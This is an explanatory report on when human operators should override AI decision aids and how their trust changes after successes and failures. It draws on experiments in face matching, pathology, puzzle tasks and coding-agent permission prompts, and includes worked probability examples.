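When an aid rarely makes mistakes, even an operator with good judgement can add more errors by overriding it than they correct. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and an officer overrides 80 per cent of its wrong answers and only 5 per cent of its right ones. Over 1,000 travellers, the officer corrects 40 errors but rejects about 48 right answers. Because right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, the officer would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one just to match the aid's accuracy. With an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time, the officer would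 have to be 99 times as likely.

### How often overrides are right in face matching

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) provide enough detail in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* to count both kinds of override. In one of their experiments, 86 people recruited online judged 120 pairs of faces with no deadline. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the aid's answer on the screen from the start. For the other 40, they answered first and saw the aid's answer only if it differed from theirs, in which case they could change their own. The aid, a real face recognition network, was right on 92.5 per cent of pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

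| Per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong advice | 54 | 47 |
| Overrode right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Followed wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the aid and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Final answers that were right | 923 | 932 |

(These figures follow from the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report.)

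When the advice was on the screen from the start, people overrode 72 per cent of the aid's wrong answers and 6 per cent of its right ones. They were therefore about 12 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, which is almost exactly the ratio they needed to match this aid's accuracy. About half of their overrides were right, and they were about as accurate as the aid alone.

When people saw the aid's advice only after their own answer had disagreed with it, 54 per cent of overrides were right, and people scored slightly higher than the aid. They kept their own answer in 84 per cent of disagreements when the aid was wrong and in 41 per cent when it was right. This arrangement gave no warning when a person and the aid made the same mistake. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

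Overrides were much less successful in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, where only about one in eight was right, judging from their counts. About 65 per cent of their participants' first answers were right, compared with 88 per cent in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues.

The aids also failed on different kinds of pairs. Kokje and colleagues' participants were right at first on 74 per cent of the pairs the aid got wrong, so many of its mistakes were easy for a person to see. In the other experiment, where the researchers had put the aid's errors on relatively difficult pairs, the figure was about 45 per cent. People can override an aid well if it fails on cases they find easy, but they have little chance of noticing its mistakes if it fails mainly on cases that are hard for everyone.

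Another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments suggests that people doubt the advice more often when it is wrong. Seventy-seven people saw the aid's answer with every pair of faces. On half of the pairs, they could also press a key to see a score for how similar the aid judged the faces to be. They asked for the score on 20 per cent of the pairs the aid got wrong and 12 per cent of those it got right, and they were less likely to follow the advice when they had asked. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they were sceptical of the advice.

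If people asked to see the score because they doubted the aid, their scepticism had some basis, but not much. Wrong advice was rare, so the aid was still right on about 88 of every 100 pairs for which people asked for the score. When the advice was right, people who asked for the score did worse than people who did not.

In a third experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the aid's answer, and they did so on about a quarter of pairs. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked to see it when they were unsure of their own answer. Their overall accuracy was no better.

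### When experts should have overridden the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite mistake, in which experts give up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. They asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

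The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to give a reliable result. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it correctly placed the sample above or below that minimum.

The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 cases, their estimate crossed the line to the AI's side, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The 38 harmful changes were about 7 per cent of all estimates, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. This figure doesn't measure how often experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many cases where the AI was right or the expert had already made the same mistake.

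Even so, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This can happen because a large improvement often leaves an estimate on the same side of the threshold for sequencing, while a small mistake sometimes moves it across. If the true figure is 55 per cent, changing an estimate from 80 to 60 removes 20 points of error, but the sample counts as suitable for sequencing at either estimate. If the true figure is 26, changing an estimate from 27 to 23 adds only two points of error but wrongly rules the sample out.

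Harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because they did not test the difference statistically, and the errors varied so much that a gap of eight points between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

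The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is somewhat stronger. As mentioned earlier, the average weight they gave its estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and this difference was statistically significant. However, the researchers used a version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of a change:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

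If an expert first estimates 40, the AI estimates 60 and the expert's final estimate is 30, the formula gives 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the advice. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, so some of the measured reliance may be ordinary inconsistency. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much estimates vary on their own.

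The same problem affects the most encouraging result, which suggests that experts could largely tell good advice from bad. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

But some of this difference would appear even if nobody read the advice. Suppose the true figure is 40 per cent, and an expert carelessly estimates 60 at first. If the AI estimates 45 and the expert independently revises theirs to 45, the expert will seem to have adopted the advice completely. An expert whose first estimate was better than the AI's is more likely to arrive at a similar figure after looking again.

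### Confidence and experience

People are more likely to override an aid when they are confident in their own judgement. The pathologists' reliance was about 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence they had reported, on a five-point scale, when working alone. Experience had a larger effect, with reliance falling by about 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience. It was therefore about 0.18 lower among those with more than 15 years' experience than among those with less than five, although only two people were in the lowest band.

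Experienced experts are right to rely less on an AI if they are more accurate than their colleagues or better at spotting its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced experts may also underuse accurate advice. By contrast, reliance rose by 0.08 for each point of confidence in the estimates made with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more, but agreeing with it could equally have made them more confident.

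When a person and an aid disagree about a case with two possible answers, only one of them is right, so the person's confidence in their own answer can be a useful cue to whether the aid is wrong. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which people made a visual judgement and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. They changed their answer in only 30 per cent of disagreements. They did so more often when the judgement was difficult and when their first answer was wrong, so they evidently had some sense of when they had made a mistake.

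Kokje and colleagues asked participants how confident they were after each disagreement. People were more confident when they had rejected wrong advice than when they had rejected right advice. But people who switched answers were no more confident when the new answer was right than when it was wrong. Confidence was therefore a better guide to whether an override was right than to whether a switch was right.

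Confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, describes one experiment that raised people's confidence by making them feel powerful and another that lowered it by making them anxious. In both, people with more confidence gave less weight to advice. Feeling powerful does not make anyone better at a task, so an operator who feels powerful may override the AI more often without getting better at choosing when to do it. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who felt sure were also not always right.

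### Easy cases and earlier errors

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how the difficulty of a case and the quality of an AI affect people's independence from the AI. They analysed data from 35 people who looked at pictures of structures made of coloured blocks and coloured squares on a grid to show how each structure would look from above or below. In an unaided practice round, people got 99 per cent of squares right for the easy view from above and 49 per cent for the hard view from below.

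Each person then solved ten puzzles with an AI that was good, medium or poor. Nobody knew which AI they had, and there was no feedback or time limit. The AI's suggestion appeared only after the person had filled in four squares. The medium AI got a single square wrong in four of its ten suggestions, while the poor AI made several mistakes in all ten.

| | Squares right, AI alone | Squares right, person with AI, easy view | Squares right, person with AI, hard view |
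|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Medium AI | 97.5% | 98% | 84% |
| Poor AI | 49% | 94% | 75% |

On easy puzzles, people stayed accurate even with the poor AI because they could see the right answer themselves and overrode its mistakes. On hard puzzles, people with the poor AI did worse than those with the good one, but much better than they had in practice. People can override a bad suggestion and still use part of it, as some said they did when they copied the orientation of the AI's answer and corrected the colours.

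People were less sensible about when to override the medium AI. They agreed with 96 per cent of its squares on easy puzzles but only 83 per cent on hard ones, where they most needed its help. If they had copied its answers to the hard puzzles, they would have got 97.5 per cent of squares right instead of 84 per cent. Cao and Huang suggest that the AI's occasional mistakes made people hesitant to trust it when a puzzle was difficult. Average trust was 6.2 out of 7 with the good AI and 4.3 with the medium one, a large difference for four wrong squares in ten puzzles. Only ten people used the medium AI, so this result needs repeating.

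Errors that people have already seen are thus a poor guide to when to override an AI if people don't consider how serious or common those errors were. The medium AI was equally accurate on both kinds of puzzle. Its mistakes were no reason to reject the rest of its answers, especially on puzzles where people's own answers were much worse.

Cao and Huang also found that agreement fell from 98 per cent with the good AI to 90 per cent with the medium one and 55 per cent with the poor one. They infer that people adjusted their reliance to the AI's quality. But someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would have agreed with 100, 97.5 and 49 per cent of its squares, so agreement would have fallen even if people had never considered how good the AI was.

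Eye tracking showed that on easy puzzles, people spent about 9 per cent of their looking time on the AI's answer in the first half of the period after it appeared, and about 17 per cent in the second half. This fits what many of them said afterwards, that they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. On hard puzzles, the share was about 17 per cent throughout. A tight deadline would probably make it harder to leave the comparison until the end.

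The correlation between time spent looking at the AI's answer and agreeing with it was only 0.19, although the abstract calls it strong. Looking time therefore accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in agreement. It was more closely related to how much people said they had relied on the AI (0.30 on easy puzzles and 0.37 on hard ones) and unrelated to how much they said they trusted it. A person may look at a suggestion for a long time to copy it or because something about it seems wrong.

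### Obvious errors and high stakes

The best reason to override an aid should be an error the operator can see in the case at hand. If the aid recommends bombing a position with civilians and no enemies, the operator can tell that the advice is bad without knowing the aid's past record.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on simulated drone strikes, suggests that even this cue does not always work. The attack rates that Salatino and colleagues reported could not show whether people had followed the AI. The preprint tested this more directly, with a similar task and again with cadets and officers. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, and participants were more likely to make these wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them. At least some people therefore failed to override advice they had good grounds to reject. Time pressure did not increase this effect,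 contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

The preprint's explanation is that moral decisions may withstand time pressure better than researchers had thought. The errors may instead have been so obvious that even hurried people could notice them, in which case more time would not have helped. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds. Comparing several vehicles takes longer than noticing that a target is surrounded by civilians, so a deadline is more likely to make people miss errors in the choice of vehicle.

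In both the preprint and the earlier experiment by Salatino and colleagues, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI advised them. In the earlier experiment, moral dilemmas were particularly sensitive to time pressure, which lowered felt responsibility from 74 to 70 on the scale from −100 to 100. In the preprint, people appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave wrong advice. This suggests they recognised some of its errors, but does not show that they overrode its advice.

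High stakes can change which errors are worth risking, but they do not by themselves make the aid more likely to be wrong. In the earlier baggage example, high stakes may justify searching a bag that the aid has probably cleared correctly, but they would not justify letting through a bag that the aid has flagged.

Higher stakes can also lead people to put more effort into a decision, but the effort does not always improve their overrides. Haduong and Smith's penalties made people slower but not consistently better at resisting wrong advice, perhaps because fake reviews are so hard to detect that extra thought gave them no better grounds for overriding. The radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues were less swayed by early advice on critical findings, but they had no deadline and had the training to benefit from a closer look.

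## How does trust change as the system succeeds and fails?

Operators' trust in an aid usually rises slowly while the aid works well and falls quickly when it makes a mistake. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied these changes in people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave two pumps and a heater to automatic controllers or run them by hand, so the experiments showed how much people both trusted and used the automation.

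### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first of these experiments. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose gradually while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40.

Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial using trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. A simplified version, with invented numbers and a ten-point scale, is

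trust now = 0.6 × previous trust + 3.2 (minus 2 if there is a fault)

Without faults, trust settles at 8. A single fault lowers it to 6, and it then recovers to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 over the next three trials. Lee and See call this inertia because part of a fault's effect carries over to later trials.

People's use of the automation also depended on their self-confidence. They tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted the controllers more than their own ability to run the plant by hand, and to take over when they didn't. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone would account for less, since the individual biases reflected people's general attitudes to automation.

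If operators take over when their trust in the automation falls below their self-confidence, the timing of faults can matter as much as their number. Suppose the operator in the example rates their self-confidence at 5. Three faults spaced ten trials apart never lower trust below about 6, so the operator keeps using the automation. Three faults in a row lower trust to 6, 4.8 and 4.1, so the operator takes over after the second.

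Distrust can then last, because operators who run a pump themselves can't see how well an automatic controller would run it. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. A face-matching aid that always displays its answer avoids this problem, since even an officer who ignores the answers can see them. The problem remains for software that people have to call up, such as the missile planner described earlier.

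High trust can also sustain itself. Lee found that operators monitored automation less often when they trusted it more, and Muir and Moray (1996) found the same. Operators are therefore more likely to miss a fault in automation they trust, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

### How much one failure costs

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changed after each piece of advice. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then completed 40 trials, in which they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a simulated aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. After each trial, they learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

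| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

(People almost never abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with, so the table omits those cases.)

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. When participants were right both times, for example, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and right advice raised it by 1.2. (A stronger reaction to failure is not necessarily irrational.)

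The effect also depended on the person's own first answer. Right advice raised trust more when the first answer was wrong, presumably because the aid supplied something the person lacked. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer was right, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

When people's first answer was right and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust in the aid fell more if they followed the advice than if they rejected it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same kind of error in both cases. Another possible explanation is that people follow wrong advice mainly when they trust the aid more, so their trust has further to fall.

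At these rates, trust would stay level if roughly one recommendation in four were wrong. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70 per cent aid, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid. The changes in trust did not differ significantly in size between the three aids, so the least reliable aid seems to have ended with less trust simply because it failed more often.

### A model with hidden levels of trust

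Asking people to rate their trust after every case is impractical in most jobs. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) instead infers trust from people's decisions. Its 245 participants, recruited online, predicted whether each of 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, using seven facts such as age and occupation. Each profile came with an AI's prediction, which was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Participants learned the right answer immediately after each decision.

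The researchers used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few trust states, which nobody can observe directly, and that the next state depends on the current one but not on earlier ones. The model has three parts:

P(first state | person's background, first case)

P(new state | old state, new case, feedback on the last case)

P(accepting the advice | state, case, feedback on the last case)

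The feedback records whether the participant accepted or rejected the last advice and whether that advice was right. The researchers fitted the model by finding the probabilities that made the participants' actual decisions most likely. A version with three states worked best, and they labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often participants in each state accepted the advice.

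In a simplified example with invented numbers, a border officer accepts an aid's advice 50 per cent of the time in the low state, 70 per cent in the medium state and 90 per cent in the high state. Right advice gives the officer a 20 per cent chance of moving up one state, and wrong advice gives a 50 per cent chance of moving down one. The officer starts in the medium state.

| Case | Low | Medium | High | Chance of accepting the advice | The advice turns out to be |
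|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70% | right |
| 2 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 74% | wrong |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 64% | right |

The chance of accepting the advice on the second case is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90, or 74 per cent. The error then lowers it to 64 per cent on the third case. Correct advice on the third case raises it only to about 68 per cent.

The model can also infer the officer's state from what they do. If the officer accepts the advice on the third case, the probability that they were in the high state rises from 10 to 14 per cent, and the probability of the low state falls from 40 to 31 per cent.

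The full model predicted individual decisions better than five alternatives, including one in which people weighed costs and benefits using the AI's past accuracy. Removing feedback from either the second or the third part made its predictions worse. This suggests that the last result affects the next decision both by changing trust and more directly.

Participants in the high-trust state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in it after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. Those in the low-trust state were 12 points more likely to leave it after rejecting correct advice than after rejecting wrong advice. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that correct advice increases trust more when the person's own answer was wrong.

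People in the low state were 19 points more likely to stay there after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice. If the states represented trust, we would expect the opposite. The researchers did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI, so the low state may partly reflect something else, such as a preference for judging each case on its merits.

### Early errors and errors on easy cases

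According to Lee and See, poor initial reliability lowers trust and reliance even after the automation improves. Trust also holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and rises.

The simple equation for the pasteurisation plant can't explain this, because if people carry over 60 per cent of a loss of trust from one trial to the next, less than 1 per cent remains after ten good trials. Lee and See's explanation is that people stop using a system they distrust, so its later successes do little to restore their trust. This should matter less for an aid whose advice always appears, although someone who has stopped trusting it may mostly ignore it.

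Trust can fall sharply even after a good start, as the pump fault on trial 26 showed. People who expect automation to be perfect may even stop using it when they find it isn't. Direct evidence about the timing of errors has been scarce. Sanchez wrote in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that earlier research had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

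One might expect errors on easy cases to damage trust more than errors on hard ones, since a person who finds a case easy may wonder what else the aid gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite two studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it erred on easy tasks. Their own experiment tested whether such errors also reduce reliance.

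In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for errors on hard diagrams, a difference that was not significant. But errors on easy diagrams did more to lower people's expectations, measured by questionnaire, of how useful AI would be to them.

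Bids fell much less than the tool's record alone would justify. If the tool worked as often for participants as it had in the demonstration, the break-even price would drop from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate. They also saw a summary of the tool's results before bidding, which may have led them to focus on the number of errors instead of the kind.

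In many jobs, errors on easy cases could affect trust more than errors on hard ones, even if people reacted equally to every error they noticed. This is because an operator who never learns the right answer can notice the aid's mistakes only on cases they can judge for themselves.

People can also cope with errors they understand. Lee and See report that a small but unpredictable fault lowered trust more than a large constant one, and that people used faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

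### Errors, corrections and reliance

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six papers and concluded that when people report less trust in an AI, their reliance on it does not always fall as much. Only one of the six, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Reliance fell less than trust ratings in that experiment, but one result is weak support for a general pattern, and a change on a rating scale is hard to compare with a change in behaviour.

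Lee and Moray's work suggests why an operator's trust could fall without a change in reliance. If trust falls from 8 to 6 but the operator's self-confidence is only 5, they still have reason to use the aid, and their reliance may not change until the next error.

Correcting an AI's errors may also affect trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in images. Those who adjusted the system's boxes around the objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Participants also thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. In a similar task with text, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, people thought the system improved. Operators' trust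 can therefore change even when an aid's reliability is constant.

An AI may not gain trust by correcting a human expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated adviser, who in some versions failed to notice an invalid course. Sometimes an AI caught the mistake, and every final schedule was correct. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they trusted an AI that had caught one no more than an AI that had nothing to correct.

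The same team found a similar pattern in medicine. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 166 people imagined being patients while watching a technician perform an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician's errors lowered their opinion of the technician but had comparatively little effect on their trust in the AI. However, they rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked the AI for help or worked without it.

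These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose participants gained more trust in the aid when it was right and their own first answer was wrong. But that difference was only 0.7 points out of 100 per trial. The course-planning experiment could hardly have detected an effect that small, because each person saw only one interaction and only 109 people had an AI. Its participants were also receiving an expert's help, not making the decisions themselves, and the AI was never wrong.

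### Learning under a deadline

None of the experiments in this section varied time pressure while tracking trust over many trials. The deadline experiments described earlier mainly compared average accuracy and reliance between conditions. The effect of a deadline on learning therefore has to be inferred largely from findings about people who were not hurried.

A deadline leaves operators little time to work out why an aid was wrong. Suppose a face-matching aid fails mainly on old photographs. An officer who has time to examine its mistakes may notice the pattern and continue to trust the aid on recent photographs. A hurried officer may see only that it sometimes fails, and trust it less on everything. This distrust may become a habit that continues after the time pressure eases, as in the experiments where people's responses to time pressure persisted after it ended.

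Hurrying could also make an aid seem worse than it is. Li and colleagues warn that their model may not apply when people don't get immediate feedback, and they list agreement between the person and the AI as one influence on reliance. An officer who never learns the right answers might judge the aid by how often it agrees with them. In an earlier example, the aid was right on 90 of 100 pairs. It agreed with the officer on 74 pairs when there was ample time but on only 62 in a hurry, because the officer made more mistakes when hurried. An officer who judged the aid by agreement would therefore trust it less in a hurry, when it was most useful.

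The opposite could happen if the advice comes first and the officer has no time to check it. Without an answer of their own, the officer would rarely notice a disagreement and could keep trusting even a poor aid. An experiment could test both predictions by varying the deadline and whether the advice comes first, withholding the right answers, and asking for trust ratings throughout.

When feedback comes late, an officer may keep trusting a system after it has begun to fail. If an officer checks 30 travellers an hour and learns the results the next day, a camera fault at the start of an eight-hour shift could affect 240 decisions before the officer's trust begins to fall. The officer may also have forgotten the individual cases by then, which would make it harder to see what the errors had in common.

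Operators don't learn the outcome of every decision, and the outcomes they do learn can mislead them about how accurate the aid is. Suppose ten of 10,000 travellers are impostors, and an aid flags eight of them along with 100 honest travellers. If officers check only the travellers it flags, they will learn of all 100 false alarms. They may come to distrust the aid's warnings, yet have no way of learning that it misses one impostor in five.

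## How much should a good record or a handled edge case count?

Suppose a face-matching aid has judged 200 recent photographs without a mistake and is then used on a traveller whose photograph is 15 years old. The officer has a few seconds to decide whether the aid's record applies to this case. Whether it does depends mostly on how many old photographs the record includes.

### Separate records for separate kinds of case

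The simplest estimate of an aid's reliability assumes that, before any evidence, every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely (a uniform prior). If the aid is then right in s of n cases, its expected reliability is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is called the beta-binomial estimate. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes never gives an estimated success rate of 100%.

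| | Record | Expected reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 200 of 200 | 99.5% | 98.2% to almost 100% |
| Edge cases | 3 of 4 | 67% | 28% to 95% |
| All cases together | 203 of 204 | 99.0% | 97.3% to 99.9% |

An officer who pools all 204 cases will expect the aid to be right 99 per cent of the time, even on an old photograph. But the four edge cases are too few to tell whether the aid is usually wrong about old photographs or nearly always right.

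Routine successes are still useful because they show that the aid isn't simply broken. They might justify a more optimistic starting assumption, such as nine imaginary successes and one failure. That would raise the edge-case estimate from 67 to 86 per cent and leave the routine estimate at 99.5 per cent. With only four edge cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, which should therefore have a good basis, such as the vendor's tests on similar photographs.

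A fifth edge case would move the original estimate to 71 per cent if the aid got it right and to 57 per cent if it didn't. Another routine success would add about two thousandths of a percentage point to the routine estimate. The aid would have to get 58 edge cases right in a row to reach a 95 per cent chance that it is more than 95 per cent reliable on them. That would take about 3,000 travellers, at four edge cases in every 204.

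Even a very large study can contain too few rare cases to judge an AI's performance on them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. Only 21 women of mixed ethnicity in the study had cancer, too few to show whether the AI did worse than human readers in that group. The researchers estimate that a fair comparison to within five percentage points needs 150 to 200 cancers per group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

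Long runs of routine cases may also make people check less. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people are careless.

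A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Fifty harmless requests are good evidence that the next one will be harmless, but that evidence no longer matters once the user has read the request and seen that it is dangerous.

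The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

### Why one failure can outweigh several successes

Suppose the officer thinks the aid is equally likely to be right on 95 per cent or on 60 per cent of old photographs. After one success, the chance that it is the better aid is

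0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

After one failure, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance that it is the better aid | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 78% |
| One success | 61% | 81% |
| Three successes | 80% | 88% |
| One failure | 11% | 64% |
| One failure, then five successes | 55% | 79% |

Both aids usually succeed, so a success is only weak evidence that an aid is the better one. A failure is eight times as likely from the worse aid, and after one failure it takes five successes in a row before the better aid is again the more likely one.

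The same imbalance applies whenever someone expects an aid to be right more often than wrong. If m is the chance they give it of being right on the next case, then

m × (rise after a success) = (1 − m) × (fall after a failure)

Operators should not be able to predict which way their estimate of an aid's reliability will move on average, because if they could, they should have moved it already. If they expect the aid to be right 80 per cent of the time, a failure should therefore lower the estimate four times as much as a success raises it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice moved trust about three times as far as right advice, which is the ratio for an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time.

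By the same rule, a handled edge case should count heavily if the operator expected the aid to fail. But in a task with two possible answers, a guess is right half the time. One success can therefore at most double the odds that the aid is competent rather than guessing, so a 50 per cent chance that it is competent rises to at most 67 per cent. An exact count of 37 vehicles in a drone image would be much stronger evidence, because a guess is unlikely to be right.

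A failure matters less when the record is long. One error after 200 routine successes lowers the estimated success rate only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent.

### What makes a record misleading

An aid can have an excellent record without any skill if one answer is nearly always right. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, an aid that answers "same person" for everyone will be right 999 times in 1,000. So its record with impostors has to be kept separate from its record with honest travellers.

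Records also become inaccurate when people check the outcome only if the operator objected. The officer in the table near the start of this report overrode the aid on 12 of 100 pairs, and the aid was right on ten of those. If a supervisor checks only these 12, the estimate of the aid's accuracy is 11/14, or 79 per cent. If the supervisor also counts the other 88 as successes because nobody complained, it is 99/102, or 97 per cent. The aid was right on 90 pairs, and eight of its ten errors were among those the officer accepted. Checking a random sample of accepted cases would reveal some of these errors.

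Even an accurate record can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues found that the mammography AI recalled 6.3 per cent of women for further tests on images from an older machine, and 10.9 per cent on those from a newer model by the same manufacturer. They had tested it mainly on images from 2015 and 2016. When they ran it on new patients at two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, it recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

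The AI still gave cancers higher scores than healthy breasts about as reliably as before, but its threshold for flagging a case no longer suited the images, so it had become much more prone to false alarms. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most earlier studies tested an AI at one site, on one device from one vendor, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

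### Learning where an aid fails

Keeping separate records helps only if people know which kinds of case to separate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn an aid's error boundary from experience. This boundary divides the cases the aid gets right from those it gets wrong.

In their online game, participants decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could not learn to judge the objects themselves. For each object, they either accepted the answer of a simulated aid called Marvin or pressed a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right answer earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Participants saw the result each time, so they could earn money by working out where Marvin failed.

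People did better when the boundary was simple. They earned less when Marvin failed on two separate combinations of features instead of one, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. One participant learned that Marvin failed on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

People found boundaries much harder to learn when there were errors on both sides. The share of people making the best choice rose towards 100 per cent when Marvin failed only on objects inside the boundary, but stayed near 50 per cent when it failed on 85 per cent of objects inside and 15 per cent of those outside. Real aids usually have errors on both sides. The face-matching aid in the earlier example gets 40 per cent of old photographs wrong and 2 or 3 per cent of recent ones.

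The payoffs may explain part of this difference. Accepting an answer that was right 85 per cent of the time earned one cent on average, compared with four when Marvin never failed outside the boundary, so people had less to gain from trusting it. The results may also overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people per condition and then removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out careless ones.

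### When an update changes the errors

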